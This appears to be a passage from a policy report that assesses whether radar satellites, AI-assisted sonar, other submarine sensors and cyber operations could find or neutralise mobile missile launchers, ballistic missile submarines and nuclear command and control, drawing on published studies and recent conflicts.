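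Small satellites are now far cheaper. Fetter and Sankaran report that a radar satellite from the Finnish company ICEYE weighs 85 kilograms and costs $5–10 million. Launching one on SpaceX's Falcon Heavy rocket, at $1,500 a kilogram, would cost about $130,000, compared with about $5.5 million on the Space Shuttle.

Such a small radar, however, can survey only about a hundredth as much ground per orbit as one of the CBO's satellites. Matching 50 of the larger satellites would therefore take about 5,000 small ones, which would cost $25–50 billion to build and about $0.6 billion to launch. If each lasted five years, maintaining the constellation for 20 years would cost $100–200 billion, not counting ground stations and data processing. At 2024 prices, MacDonald's total looks somewhat high but is of the right order of magnitude.

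Mass production could lower this cost. A Starlink communications satellite costs about $250,000, whereas each satellite in Iridium, a constellation of the late 1990s, cost about $50 million. If a small radar satellite fell to $1 million, the same 20-year programme would cost a little over $20 billion. Even large numbers of small satellites would not fully replace large radars, because slow vehicles are harder to pick out with a small antenna. But satellites are getting cheaper, so their cost alone is not a reliable protection for mobile missiles.

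Earlier planners were also too optimistic about cost. Li recounts that Discoverer II, an American programme of the late 1990s, was supposed to provide 24 radar satellites for less than $10 billion over 20 years. Congress ended the programme in 2000 because it doubted the costs and the schedule.

### How launchers can hide, and how a searcher can respond

MacDonald's stronger objection is that a defender could defeat the radars with measures that are cheap or already available. This could be decisive because, as the Stanton proposal explains, radar is the only satellite sensor that can watch wide areas at night and through cloud.

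A launcher can make itself much harder to see by choosing the right road. Li modelled a moving-target radar that cannot see vehicles almost directly beneath it, at elevations above 70 degrees. Ten-metre buildings three metres from the launcher would also block the view at elevations below about 51 degrees, leaving the radar less than a one-in-four chance of seeing it. The radar's chances are slightly better in a valley with 45-degree slopes and almost nil on a road with trees on both sides. The searcher can counter this by having several satellites in view at once, so that one of them has a view along the road.

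A moving-target radar detects only movement towards or away from it, so it can lose a launcher that drives across its line of sight. Li calculates that a launcher doing this at 20 kilometres an hour would disappear for 36 to 100 seconds and travel 200 to 560 metres in that time. On an empty road the radar can easily pick it up again, but at a busy junction the launcher may be impossible to tell apart from other vehicles. A second satellite at a different angle would solve this problem, and more frequent passes would leave launchers less time to dash between shelters.

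**Netting and radar stealth.** Nets can disguise a launcher's outline and its heat. To reduce its radar echo, Li proposes covering it with a flat-sided box that reflects most of the beam away from the satellite. He estimates that 21 satellites would be enough for an ordinary launcher with a ten-square-metre radar cross-section, a measure of how strongly it reflects radar. Cutting the cross-section to two square metres would raise the number to 50, and cutting it to 0.2 square metres would raise it to 200. In 2007 Li considered 200 satellites too costly. Two hundred ICEYE satellites would cost only $1–2 billion, but each is far less powerful than the radar in Li's calculation, so the low price helps the searcher less than it seems to.

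Tunnel entrances don't move, so an attacker can watch them for years or strike them to trap the launcher inside. CSIS argues that the United States has shown it can strike deeply buried sites, or deny access to them, with conventional weapons. A tunnel with many exits, some unknown to the attacker, is much safer than one with two.

**Decoys and disguise.** A defender can make real launchers look like ordinary traffic instead of building dummy ones. Fetter and Sankaran describe a 1980s Soviet programme to put an intercontinental missile in a vehicle that looked exactly like a common articulated lorry and weighed about as much as a loaded one. Even with the sharpest satellite images, a searcher could not have picked it out among hundreds of thousands of others. The searcher would have to follow each disguised launcher from its base or detect it some other way, such as by its escorts or radio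 signals. AI could also help the defender. Fetter and Sankaran expect generative AI to produce convincing false transmissions, and think a force could cheaply deploy hundreds of decoy transmitters for each real one.

**Jamming.** A jammer hides the radar's faint echoes in noise, but groups of satellites can locate the jammer by triangulating its transmissions. The searcher could then attack it or direct other sensors to the area. A defender can make this response less effective by placing jammers in many areas that contain no launchers.

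**Attacks on satellites.** Russia and China have both developed anti-satellite weapons, and Fetter and Sankaran cite indications that they plan to use them early in a war. Cheap satellites weaken this countermeasure more than any other. Destroying a few satellites would open wide gaps in a constellation of 50 large radar satellites but do little harm to a constellation of thousands, whose owner could also launch replacements in batches.

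Several of the searcher's replies consist mainly of buying more satellites, which is becoming easier, but more satellites do not help against a well-disguised lorry or an unknown tunnel. In his 2023 talk, MacDonald argued that simple operating habits are enough to keep launchers survivable today. A force still has to adopt those habits, and outsiders can seldom tell whether it has.

Li advised China to move a few missiles at a time in peacetime, in cloudy weather and without their warheads, and then hide them. Small vehicles could bring the warheads later. Moving in peacetime avoids the alarm that a sudden dispersal might cause in a crisis. But the plan requires the force to keep many hiding sites secret, and its crews would depend on the warheads arriving in time.

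An attacker can avoid much of this contest by striking before the launchers leave their garrisons. Fetter and Sankaran warn that satellites able to detect preparations for dispersal could give an attacker that chance, even if they could never follow the launchers afterwards. Airpower advocates make a related argument about conventional war. Kemp's *Countering Mobile Missiles*, a study for the Mitchell Institute for Aerospace Studies, proposes attacking the whole launch cycle, using satellites and stealth aircraft from the start of a campaign.

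### What launcher hunts have achieved

No country has tried to destroy another's nuclear missile launchers, so the evidence comes from conventional wars. Sceptics usually begin with the hunt for Iraq's Scud missiles in 1991. The US Air Force's official study of the war, the *Gulf War Air Power Survey*, found no indisputable proof that aircraft had destroyed any mobile launchers, rather than decoys or other vehicles. There is no documented use of AI in that campaign.

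Long and Green (2015) argue in *Stalking the Secure Second Strike* that scholars have greatly overestimated how hard it is to find mobile nuclear forces. According to CSIS's summary, they consider the Scud hunt a poor guide because the available intelligence and the stakes were so different from those in an attack on strategic forces. A country preparing for nuclear war can study the same missile units for decades and spend accordingly. Long and Green write that the United States did this during the Cold War, investing heavily in signals interception and other ways to track Soviet mobile missiles, and that it succeeded more than outside analysts realised.

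They support the argument with an example from the 1950s, when most strategists at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the Air Force, thought the Soviet Union was too large and secretive for the United States to find its bomber bases. American intelligence had already located many of them. One project, code-named Wringer, questioned more than 300,000 people who had returned from the Soviet Union after the Second World War. From 1960, Corona satellites photographed the country in detail.

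This is a good reason to distrust confident statements from people without access to secret intelligence. It is weaker evidence about launchers, because an air base, unlike a mobile launcher, stays where it is once found. Intercepted signals can help track a moving unit, but a force can switch to landlines or very short bursts. Long and Green also decline to say whether an American first strike would have succeeded at any particular time. Their case rests on people, cameras and signals intelligence, not on AI in the modern sense.

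Israel's campaign against Iran in June 2025, Operation Rising Lion, is a more recent test. Israel says it destroyed 120 launchers, a third of Iran's pre-war force, and prevented a planned barrage of 1,000 missiles. CSIS reports that Iran's first two waves contained 150 missiles and later ones only tens. It attributes the result to years of intelligence work, infiltration of the Iranian military and attack drones that agents had smuggled into the country. CSIS does not credit AI, but Israeli analysts may have used it to sort their intelligence.

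The fall in missile fire suggests that the attacks had a real effect, even if the launcher count is an Israeli claim. The campaign was impressive as damage limitation but fell far short of a disarming strike, because two-thirds of the launchers survived by Israel's own figures. Israel could also attack in repeated waves, whereas a nuclear attacker would have to destroy nearly everything at once. Israeli aircraft could also operate over Iran. According to CSIS, aircraft or drones can wait over an area for a launcher to appear only if the attacker controls the air, and the United States could not count on such control over China.

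A longer campaign began on 28 February 2026, when the United States and Israel launched airstrikes on Iran. President Trump's stated aims included destroying Iran's ballistic missile capabilities (Sullivan, *Has Trump achieved his goals in the war with Iran?*, Reuters, 2026). In early June, Trump said that 22 percent of Iran's missile arsenal remained (*US Hits Iran Radar Sites; Trump Says Missile Arsenal Down to 22%*, Deccan Chronicle, 2026). That percentage refers to missiles, so it would fall when Iran fired them or when bombs hit a depot, without anyone finding a launcher on the road.

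Iran's state broadcaster, Press TV, gives the opposite account. Its *Empty crates, decoys and desperation* (2026) claims that footage of American strikes shows them hitting decoys, empty crates and abandoned boats. Both governments have reasons to exaggerate, and neither claim establishes how many launchers the strikes destroyed or whether AI helped to find them. The war was still unresolved after six months, according to Scripps News' *After six months of war in Iran* (2026).

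These wars are also an uncertain guide to nuclear ones because, as Fetter and Sankaran note, an attacker may learn to see through countermeasures during a long conventional conflict, or over a series of them, but would probably have no such chance before a nuclear war. By 2026 Israel had fought one campaign against Iran's launchers and could study what its sensors had missed. An attacker facing Russian or Chinese launchers would rely on methods it had never tried against them in war.

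## Detecting ballistic missile submarines

Strategic anti-submarine warfare is the effort to find, follow and, if ordered, sink an enemy's ballistic missile submarines. A navy has to detect a submarine, distinguish it from everything else in the sea, and follow it for as long as an attack might be ordered. Unlike a force hunting mobile launchers, it has no road network to narrow the search. Navies mostly use equipment they bought to protect their ships from attack submarines, which hunt ships and other submarines.

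### Why navies listen for submarines

Sound is the only signal from a deep submarine that regularly carries for many kilometres. It comes from the propeller, water flowing over the hull, and above all machinery. A diesel-electric submarine can switch off its engine and run on batteries, but a nuclear one has to keep its reactor and steam plant going. According to *Is America's Dominance Below the Seas Coming to an End?*, a study by the Washington defence think tank CSBA, the US Navy discovered in early exercises that the continuous noise from its own nuclear boats was audible at long range.

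Passive sonar listens with hydrophones, or underwater microphones, and makes no sound that could warn the submarine. The passive sonar equation gives the conditions for a detection:

*SE* = *SL* − *TL* − *NL* + *AG* − *DT*

Every term is in decibels, a logarithmic scale on which adding 3 decibels doubles the power and adding 10 multiplies it by ten.

- *SL*, the source level, is the loudness of the submarine, converted to a standard distance of one metre.
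- *TL*, the transmission loss, is how much the sound weakens on its way to the sonar.
- *NL*, the noise level, is the background from waves, shipping, animals and the searcher's own vessel.
- *AG*, the array gain, is the benefit of combining many hydrophones to favour sound from one direction.
- *DT*, the detection threshold, is the ratio of signal to noise that the operator or software needs for a chosen chance of detection and a chosen rate of false alarms.
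- *SE*, the signal excess, is what remains. The sonar will probably detect the submarine if it is above zero.

Better software mainly lowers *DT*. It cannot make the submarine louder or the sea quieter.

*Undersea nuclear forces* (Stefanick, 2025) cites a Chinese source from the early 2000s that put the source level of China's Type 094 missile submarine at 120 decibels. If, for example, the noise level is 65 decibels, the array gain 20 and the detection threshold 5, the sound can lose 120 − 65 + 20 − 5 = 70 decibels on its way to the sonar and still be detected.

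In deep water, sound at first spreads out as a sphere, and its loss in decibels is 20 × log₁₀(*r*), where *r* is the distance in metres. If sonar can detect a submarine after a loss of up to 70 decibels, its range is 3.2 kilometres. If better processing then cuts the detection threshold from 5 decibels to 2, the sound can lose 73 decibels and still be detected, which extends the range to 4.5 kilometres, or 1.4 times as far.

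In shallow water the surface and seabed confine the sound, so beyond a certain distance it spreads only horizontally. The loss then rises by only 10 × log₁₀ of the distance. If this begins one kilometre from the submarine, the same sonar has a range of 10 kilometres, and the 3-decibel gain doubles it to 20. Either way, making the submarine 3 decibels quieter cancels the gain.

Three decibels is also small compared with the natural variation of the sea. Stefanick reports that noise in the deep South China Sea varies by a factor of 100, or 20 decibels, between winter and summer. East of Hainan, where China bases its missile submarines, a small change of direction can alter transmission loss by 20 to 30 decibels. Shipping has recently been raising noise in the Barents Sea, a Russian patrol area, by about 10 decibels a decade. On its own, a 10-decibel increase would cut a sonar's range to about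 a third under spherical spreading and to a tenth under cylindrical spreading. *Climate Change and Military Power* (2024) finds that warming seas shorten detection ranges in most areas it covers.

Chinese naval researchers have estimated from how far away American sonars could detect Chinese submarines in the Miyako Strait, a 250-kilometre gap in Japan's southern islands. Stefanick reproduces their results for an array towed behind a ship and for SOSUS, the US Navy's network of long seabed arrays. Broadband detection adds up sound over many frequencies, while narrowband detection picks out the steady tones of rotating machinery.

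| Submarine's speed | Towed array, broadband | Towed array, narrowband | SOSUS, broadband | SOSUS, narrowband |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 1–3 km | 1–6 km | 5–52 km | 30–63 km |
| Fast | 3–46 km | 4–49 km | 50–89 km | 52–90 km |

Two seabed arrays could cover the strait at the longest detection range for a slow submarine, but it would take 25 at the shortest. Slowing down can therefore reduce a submarine's chance of being detected by more than years of software development can increase it.

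### When Soviet submarines could not hide

Submarines have failed to stay hidden before. The US Navy quietened its own nuclear submarines early and built SOSUS, a network of seabed hydrophones, off the American coast and at chokepoints on the Soviet routes to the open ocean. The Naval Submarine League, an American association for submariners and their supporters, writes that this gave the United States a significant advantage over the relatively noisy Soviet boats.

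American attack submarines used that advantage to follow Soviet missile submarines on patrol. Stefanick quotes Admiral David Jeremiah, a former commander of the Pacific Fleet, who recalled that the navy could "do a body count" of Soviet missile submarines in port and at sea. American submarines trailed those at sea. Jeremiah was confident that the United States could seriously damage the force at very short notice in almost any circumstances.

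This is one commander's recollection, but other evidence supports it. In a 1972 assessment, the CIA concluded that the Soviet navy knew of American proposals to trail its missile submarines and expected them to meet Western submarines on the way to the open sea. Long and Green argue that American intelligence tracked Soviet submarines and mobile missiles much more successfully than most scholars believed. Soviet submarines were vulnerable at the time, but this could not have been learned from public sources.

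The advantage slowly eroded from the mid-1970s, after a spy ring led by John Walker, an American naval officer, told the Soviet Union how easily the US Navy could hear Soviet submarines. Moscow also obtained quieting technology from abroad, and its later attack submarines were much quieter. Modern nuclear submarines are so hard to hear that they occasionally collide, as the British missile submarine *Vanguard* and its French counterpart *Le Triomphant* did in the Atlantic in 2009. Stefanick thinks the United States is very unlikely to regain such a large advantage over Russia or China.

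### Machine learning on passive sonar

A neural network can learn from sonar recordings to pick out faint tones, follow them as they drift in frequency, and distinguish a submarine from a fishing boat or a whale. It can also monitor many hydrophones at once, continuously. In the sonar equation, the network lowers the detection threshold at the same rate of false alarms.

The false-alarm rate matters because a sonar network makes thousands or millions of decisions every hour, nearly all of them about empty water. If it makes a million decisions an hour and wrongly reports a submarine once in 100,000, it produces 240 false contacts a day. Raising the detection threshold would remove many of them but would also discard weak signals from real submarines. A better classifier would miss fewer submarines at the same false-alarm rate, but the trade-off would remain.

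Under ideal conditions, a navy can also gain 3 decibels by doubling the length of its hydrophone array, or by listening about four times as long with a simple detector that adds up sound energy. But long arrays are awkward to tow, and a moving submarine may not stay in range. The sea also scrambles sound over distance and time, which limits both methods. Software that achieves the same gain with existing hydrophones is therefore valuable, particularly because a navy can install it across a whole fleet.

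Stefanick's review of published work finds that neural networks can beat older classifiers when they have enough training data, and that the most successful systems combine them with models of ocean physics. Neural networks still perform worse when the signal is weak compared with the noise, as it normally is for a quiet missile submarine. No comprehensive study shows how well they work as noise and sound transmission change from place to place. A navy also has few recordings of a rival's newest submarines at patrol speed to train them on, because it must find a submarine before it can record it.

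*Seeing Through “Transparent Oceans”* (Sanchez, *International Security*, 2026) is the most thorough recent comparison of detection methods. Sanchez examined quantum sensors, AI, sensors in space, advanced acoustic sensors and lasers, and concluded that only AI applied to passive sonar can improve the detection of missile submarines. He describes the improvement as evolutionary rather than revolutionary, and thinks a threat to these submarines is highly unlikely to emerge in the coming decades.

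In a seminar at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), Sanchez explained why he rejected the alternatives. In *Assessing the SSBN Detection Capabilities of Emerging Technologies*, he argues that quantum sensors and advanced acoustic sensors do not address the problems that currently limit detection, and that space-based sensors and lasers would need advances far beyond what seems plausible in the foreseeable future. He used order-of-magnitude calculations, which are precise enough to rule out a method that falls short by a factor of a thousand.

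His finding on AI is less secure than his findings on the other sensors because it relies on unclassified results for algorithms. Navies keep their best recordings and sonar software secret, and AI is improving quickly. But secret algorithms are also limited by the sonar equation and cannot recover a signal that noise has erased. AI might speed up research into new sensors as well as improve the processing of data from existing ones.

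### Other ways to sense a submarine

Active sonar sends out a pulse of sound and listens for the echo, so it can find a submarine that makes almost no noise. Its range depends on the water. In the Yellow Sea, a 10-kilohertz sonar detects submarines at roughly 3.5 to 5 kilometres, depending on the season and the depth of the sonar. Rocks, wrecks and the seabed also return echoes, and hull coatings can absorb part of the pulse. AI can help sort these echoes and combine reports from several receivers.

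The main drawback of active sonar is that a submarine can usually detect the pulse from much farther away than the sonar can detect the echo. A multistatic network reduces this problem by placing silent receivers away from the transmitter. The submarine's crew can tell where the pulse came from, but not where the receivers are. Such a network suits a navy guarding its own waters, because the navy can lay cables there and does not mind being heard. An attack submarine that transmitted inside a rival's bastion would give away its position.

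**Magnetic and quantum sensors.** A steel hull slightly distorts the Earth's magnetic field. Stefanick puts the usual detection range at about one kilometre. Quantum magnetometers use the behaviour of atoms to measure smaller distortions. But the distortion shrinks with the cube of the distance, so a sensor ten times as sensitive has only slightly more than twice the range, as Coy (2025) points out in *Assessing Quantum Magnetometry as an Emerging Detection Modality for Strategic Anti-Submarine Warfare*, a bachelor's thesis at MIT.

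Some advocates claim that quantum sensors could detect a missile submarine six kilometres away. Because a submarine's magnetic signal fades with the cube of distance, this would require 216 times the sensitivity needed at one kilometre. A range of 20 kilometres would require 8,000 times. A sensor that sensitive would also respond to rocks, waves, passing ships and changes in the Earth's magnetic field. AI can learn to subtract some of this clutter, but it can't change how quickly the signal fades. Decoys that imitate a submarine's magnetic field would also become more effective at longer detection ranges.

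**Radar detection of wakes.** A moving submarine leaves turbulence and underwater waves behind it, which can reach the surface and alter the pattern of ripples. Synthetic aperture radar on a satellite can sometimes detect the change. American and Soviet scientists have studied the effect since the 1970s. In a Chinese simulation that Stefanick quotes, the chance of detection drops sharply when the submarine is slow or deep, the wind is strong, or the radar is far away relative to its speed.

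Missile submarines on patrol are usually slow and deep. Software sensitive enough to find their faint traces would also flag ship wakes and natural currents. A neural network might distinguish submarines from these better than older methods do, but training it would require reliable examples of wakes from deep, slow submarines. Stefanick finds no evidence that satellite radar can detect such boats with high probability and few false alarms. Radar aircraft may be more useful against attack submarines in shallow bastions, where the boats have to stay near the surface and sometimes move fast.

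A laser system above the sea can send pulses of light into the water and measure what comes back. Stefanick calculates that a laser on a satellite moving at about 7,000 metres a second would have to fire about 2,000 times a second to hit a submarine ten metres wide with three pulses as it passes overhead. One published model calls for about one joule of energy per pulse, so the beam would need about two kilowatts of power, compared with around ten kilowatts for the least powerful laser weapons.

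Those two kilowatts are enough to scan only a single narrow line across the ocean, and surveying a wide strip would take many times more power. Cloud covers the Taiwan Strait between 50 and almost 80 percent of the time, and water scatters the light on the way down and back. Any object ten metres across could produce a false contact. AI could discard some of these by shape, but only if enough light returned to reveal it.

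**Fibre-optic cables.** Pressure waves slightly stretch and squeeze the glass fibres in a seabed cable, and a laser at one end can measure the strain. Stupples, a professor of electronic engineering at City St George's, University of London, wrote in The Conversation in 2025 that a single transoceanic cable could in effect become an enormous hydrophone. AI would be essential for monitoring the resulting data.

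Stupples says that this could "in principle" reveal a submarine crossing an ocean, but gives no detection range. The cable would still have to pick up the submarine's sound above the background noise, so quieting the submarine would make it harder to detect this way too. Because cables follow fixed routes, they are better suited to detecting a submarine as it crosses a line than to tracking it afterwards. Their owners would also need access to the cable ends and some protection against sabotage.

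### Could uncrewed vehicles follow a submarine?

Uncrewed vehicles carry the sensors described above to places where a navy lacks ships or would not risk a crew. The Center for Maritime Strategy's *Unmanned Vessels Threaten to Undermine the Sea-Based Deterrent* warns that AI could eventually coordinate swarms of them to find and follow missile submarines on patrol. Stupples points to *Sea Hunter*, an American uncrewed ship that has tracked a diesel-electric submarine for long periods without human intervention. This shows that an uncrewed ship can follow a submarine autonomously, but not that it can find a quiet nuclear submarine in an ocean.

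Endurance is a problem for small underwater vehicles. Stefanick describes a study from China's Dalian Naval Academy of a vehicle with an improved hydrogen power source. The vehicle could travel 560 kilometres at 19 kilometres an hour, or about 2,780 kilometres at 9.3 kilometres an hour, which would take less than 13 days. Diesel engines provide more range but are noisy. A small nuclear reactor would need the same elaborate quieting as a crewed submarine, which would make it expensive.

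Bigger vehicles weaken this objection. *China's Undersea Strategy* (Horowitz, 2026), testimony to a US congressional commission, describes two Chinese designs about 40 metres long with a range of 18,500 kilometres. At 10 kilometres an hour, covering that distance would take 11 weeks. China was testing both designs in the South China Sea in late 2025. It is unknown whether they could quietly follow another vessel for that long.

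Stefanick's stronger argument concerns communication. If short-lived vehicles follow a submarine in relay, each must call the next when its energy runs low. If a quiet call carries 10 kilometres, another vehicle must always be within about that distance, wherever the submarine goes. Spacing vehicles 10 kilometres apart over 10 million square kilometres takes 100,000 of them, plus many more in transit and under repair. Vehicles with greater endurance would need fewer handovers, but as long as they needed any, the required spacing would still depend on the range of the call. Ten kilometres is already a generous estimate, and the submarine might hear a call loud enough to carry that far.

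AI can help a vehicle navigate, avoid obstacles and decide what to investigate. Stefanick expects these abilities to mature first near home ports, where vehicles can follow planned routes and use charging stations. Hunting in distant waters is harder because software has to deal with fishing nets, currents and enemy decoys without help.

### Searching for a boat and staying with it

Stefanick also calculates how long a search by crewed attack submarines would take. A searcher that can hear targets up to 10 kilometres away sweeps a strip 20 kilometres wide, so at 10 kilometres an hour it covers 200 square kilometres every hour. He assumes that five missile submarines each patrol a separate area of 600,000 square kilometres, that the searchers already know these areas, and that two attack submarines search each one. A complete sweep takes about 63 days.

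A sweep would certainly find a stationary boat, but a moving one can wander into water that the searchers have already covered. The chance of having found it after time *t* is then approximately

*P* = 1 − e^(−*t*/*T*),

where *T* is the time for one complete sweep. Finding a given boat with 95 percent probability takes about three times *T*, or some 180 days. Even then, the chance of having found all five is only 77 percent. After 60 days, it is about 10 percent.

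By the same formula, a 3-decibel gain from better sonar processing would raise the 60-day chance of finding all five boats to about 23 percent under spherical spreading and 45 percent under cylindrical spreading. An incremental gain in sonar can therefore noticeably improve a search of a limited area. It would not reveal where all five boats are at one moment, because the searchers find them at different times and have to follow each one afterwards.

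These assumptions also favor the searchers, who know the patrol areas, never have false alarms and meet no opposition. The plan uses ten attack submarines against one country, and the US Navy had only 50 in 2022, down from 96 in 1985. The same effort would take years against American missile submarines, whose patrol areas are at least ten times larger.

A navy can avoid having to search for submarines by waiting outside a port and following each one as it leaves, as the Americans did in the Cold War. But passive sonar normally gives only the direction of a sound. To find the distance, the follower has to manoeuvre and take bearings from several positions, which usually requires it to move faster than its target without being heard. Stefanick considers long covert trailing unreliable unless the follower is both faster and quieter than its target.

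The defender can also detect a trailing submarine by routing its missile submarine past hidden seabed sensors and listening for a second boat behind it, a practice known as delousing. The defender may also find an attack submarine while it is still searching. If the defender's sensors would find the attack submarine at an average rate *a*, and the attack submarine would find the missile submarine at an average rate *b*, the probability that the defender finds its target first is *a* ÷ (*a* + *b*). If *a* is three times *b*, this probability is three in four.

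Even a large network of sensors has to join separate detections into a continuous track. The area where a submarine might be grows between detections, and the network can link false contacts into convincing tracks of submarines that do not exist. Stefanick cites theoretical work showing that once false alarms become too dense, tracking software fails even with unlimited computing power. More AI would help only if it reduced false alarms or made better use of raw sensor data, and sending raw data across a large undersea network is difficult.

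### Bastions and the open ocean

The United States sends its missile submarines into the Atlantic and Pacific largely without escorts. They have tens of millions of square kilometres to hide in, and Stefanick considers the current Ohio class probably the quietest nuclear submarines in the world. A rival would struggle even to detect one. The submarines are most vulnerable near port, where the US Navy uses escorts and could add more sensors.

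Russia and China cannot count on their missile submarines moving freely, because their bases are close to American allies. They keep many of these submarines in bastions, which are areas guarded by ships, aircraft, mines and attack submarines. Russia probably uses the Barents and Kara seas in the Arctic and the Sea of Okhotsk in the Pacific. China's likely bastions include the South China Sea, the Yellow Sea and the shallow Bohai Gulf. Each country's bastions together cover roughly three million square kilometres.

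Chinese submarines need more protection than the newest Russian ones. US naval intelligence judged in 2009 that China's Type 094 was easier to detect than Russia's Akula attack submarines, although some Chinese sources likened it to American Los Angeles-class boats. China has since improved the design. Martinson, an American scholar of the Chinese navy, quotes Chinese officers who consider it extremely likely that their submarines are discovered as they leave port. The officers were writing about the whole submarine force and may have wanted to argue for more spending, but they had little reason to flatter the US Navy.

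Detecting a submarine as it leaves port does not guarantee finding it later. James Fanell, a retired US naval intelligence officer, told Congress in 2018 that Chinese missile submarines were not loud enough for the United States to be confident of finding them once a crisis began. He therefore wanted an American submarine to follow each one from the start of every patrol. That would take submarines away from other work, such as defending aircraft carriers or stopping an invasion of Taiwan.

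Stefanick argues that new technology will generally help the defender of a bastion more than the intruder. The defender can use active sonar freely, connect its sensors by cable, repair them and bring in aircraft when one detects a contact. It can also record local noise for years, which gives its AI better training data. Russia is developing a seabed sensor network called Harmony, and China announced in 2017 that it would spend more than two billion renminbi, about $300 million, on a seabed network in the South and East China seas.

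Countermeasures add to the intruder's difficulties:

- A decoy can play a recording of a real submarine. Shallow water strips away the high frequencies that might expose the fake at long range. Russia advertises an uncrewed decoy, Surrogat, with a range of about 1,400 kilometres, though it is unclear whether it is operational.
- Jammers can fill the water with noise or add false echoes to active sonar.
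- Remotely controlled mines can threaten attack submarines on the approaches to a port or patrol area.
- Generative AI can produce varied and convincing false signals. Stefanick expects an improvement here rather than a revolution, because simple recordings already work well.

The intruder can use some of these too. Stefanick cites a proposal from the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, for US attack submarines to enter bastions with their own decoys, jammers and uncrewed vehicles. The defender's advantage also depends on controlling the air and sea surface near home. That advantage is a good reason to doubt that an attacker could quickly sink a whole fleet, but it does not make a noisy submarine safe in every bastion.

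Bastions also have drawbacks. Ships and aircraft that guard missile submarines are unavailable for other missions, and staying close to home limits which targets the missiles can reach. In *Chinese Submarine Warfare*, a commentary from the London defence institute RUSI, Black and Kaushal (2025) calculate that a boat with China's newer JL-3 missile would have to move from the South China Sea towards the Bohai Sea to bring much of the American west coast into range. They expect the next Chinese missile submarine, the Type 096, to be quieter and better suited to long patrols, but still noisier than the best Western and Russian boats.

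### Transparent Ocean and the claim of a 5 percent chance of escape

Stupples expects a much larger change than Stefanick or Sanchez. He writes that by the 2030s the oceans may be as transparent to sensors as radar made the skies in the twentieth century. He argues that AI could combine many weak clues. For example, it could match a small magnetic disturbance, which might mean little by itself, with a faint sound and a satellite image, then send an uncrewed vessel to investigate. He also expects software to predict submarines' movements from their past behaviour.

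Combining independent sensors greatly reduces false alarms, so the idea is sound where several sensors can observe the same submarine, but getting them close enough is difficult. Stupples thinks quantum magnetometers could in theory reach tens of kilometres, which would make his network far more practical, but the cube law makes such ranges very hard to achieve. He acknowledges that the network is technically ambitious and that temperature, salt and the shape of the seabed distort signals. He does not estimate how many sensors an ocean would need, but Stefanick's calculations for uncrewed vehicles show how quickly the numbers grow.

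China's Transparent Ocean programme is the most prominent attempt to build such a network. Horowitz describes five layers:

1. sensors on the seabed, connected by cable;
2. buoys that relay data by satellite, mobile network or sound;
3. ships and aircraft;
4. observation satellites;
5. AI software, called the "Deep Blue Brain" in Chinese military writing, that combines the data.

The programme aims to pass a submarine's position straight to the forces that could attack it. Horowitz considers the programme a clear long-term threat to American undersea superiority, but reports that it is still in research and prototyping. He thinks AI is unlikely to make whole oceans transparent because communicating under water is so difficult. Chinese researchers have tested a quantum magnetometer on a drone, but tracking submarines with such sensors would require a huge network, even in the Taiwan Strait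 or the South China Sea.

In 2025, Chen's South China Morning Post article *AI could cut a submarine's survival chance to 5%* reported on a study led by Meng Hao of the China Helicopter Research and Development Institute. The study describes an AI system that combines data from helicopter-dropped sonar buoys, underwater sensors, radar and measurements of water temperature and salt content, then directs the hunt as the submarine tries to escape. According to the study, only one submarine in 20 would get away.

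Black and Kaushal point out that this number came from a computer simulation. The simulated defenders had several layers of connected active and passive sensors, and presumably detailed data on the sounds their targets make. Nothing in the reports shows that China has built and tested the sensors, processing centres and communications it would need to achieve the same result at sea. Black and Kaushal read the study as support for the idea of a layered defence in waters China already controls or at chokepoints, not as evidence of an existing capability.

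There may also be a political motive for publicising such results. The German broadcaster DW suggested that the claim might be psychological warfare. Kirchberger (2023), in *China's Submarine Industrial Base*, writes that Beijing routinely uses disinformation about its progress in advanced weapons while keeping real information about its submarines secret. This practice is a reason to discount Beijing's announcements, but not its visible investment in sensors and uncrewed vehicles.

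Even if the figure were accurate, it would not be enough for a disarming strike. If China hunted ten American missile submarines and each had an independent 5 percent chance of escaping, there would be a 40 percent chance that at least one survived, probably with 80 to 100 warheads. China would also have to hunt in the waters where those submarines patrol. *Statement for the Record* (Erickson 2026), submitted to the same commission as Horowitz's testimony, describes China's anti-submarine forces as uneven but improving. Their layered detection network is mainly inside the First Island Chain, the line of islands from Japan through Taiwan to the Philippines, and Erickson considers the forces significantly more limited beyond it. American attack submarines might have to enter the waters inside the chain in a war over Taiwan, but missile submarines can stay thousands of kilometres away.

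## AI-assisted cyber operations against nuclear command and control

An attacker who could keep launch orders from getting through might neutralise submarines and mobile launchers it had never located.

*Thermonuclear Cyberwar* (Gartzke and Lindsay 2016, published in the Journal of Cybersecurity in 2017) divides NC3 into four parts: warning sensors, command centres, nuclear forces, and the communications that connect them. Some intruders would only want to read messages and learn a rival's intentions early. Others might try to blind sensors, block real orders, send false ones or make missiles unreliable. Gartzke and Lindsay stress that what is feasible depends on the equipment in use and how the staff operate it.

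### What each failure would do

| Part of NC3 | What an intruder might cause | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Early warning | Blindness | Leaders learn of an attack only when warheads land |
| Early warning | False alarm | Leaders may retaliate against an attack that is not happening |
| Decision support | Delay, or a wrong picture of the available forces | Leaders decide too late, or choose an option their forces cannot carry out |
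| Transmission of orders | Lost contact, or a false order | Surviving weapons stay unused, or crews receive an order that no leader gave |
| Suppliers and maintenance | Hidden faults in parts, software or test equipment | Any of the failures above, possibly years later |

A short delay matters only to a force that must fire quickly. If Chinese satellites give warning three to four minutes after a submarine launches a missile, and the missile lands 14 minutes after launch, Chinese leaders have about ten minutes to decide, send the order and get their own missiles out of the silos. An intruder who delayed the warning or the order by ten minutes would prevent launch on warning. The same delay would make no difference to a submarine on patrol, which can fire days later. To stop a launch order from reaching the submarine, the intruder would have to block every communication channel for as long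 as the submarine could stay at sea, while the victim's engineers worked to restore them.

False alarms are of little use to a government planning a disarming strike, because they could provoke the launch it wants to prevent. They are more likely to come from a clumsy intrusion, or from a third party that wants two other countries to fight. Russia and the United States want two kinds of sensor to confirm an attack, so an intruder would have to make both give matching false warnings. The same rule makes it easier to stop a real attack from being confirmed, because blocking the warnings from either kind of sensor would be enough.

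Accidents have already caused false alarms at NORAD, the American and Canadian command that watches for missile attacks. According to a declassified history that Gartzke and Lindsay cite, faulty computer components, loose circuits and a training tape loaded into a live system produced false signs of a launch. NORAD's staff noticed each error and recovered. If mistakes can cause such failures, an intruder could in principle cause them too, but the intruder would also have to learn how the system works, control the effect and avoid detection.

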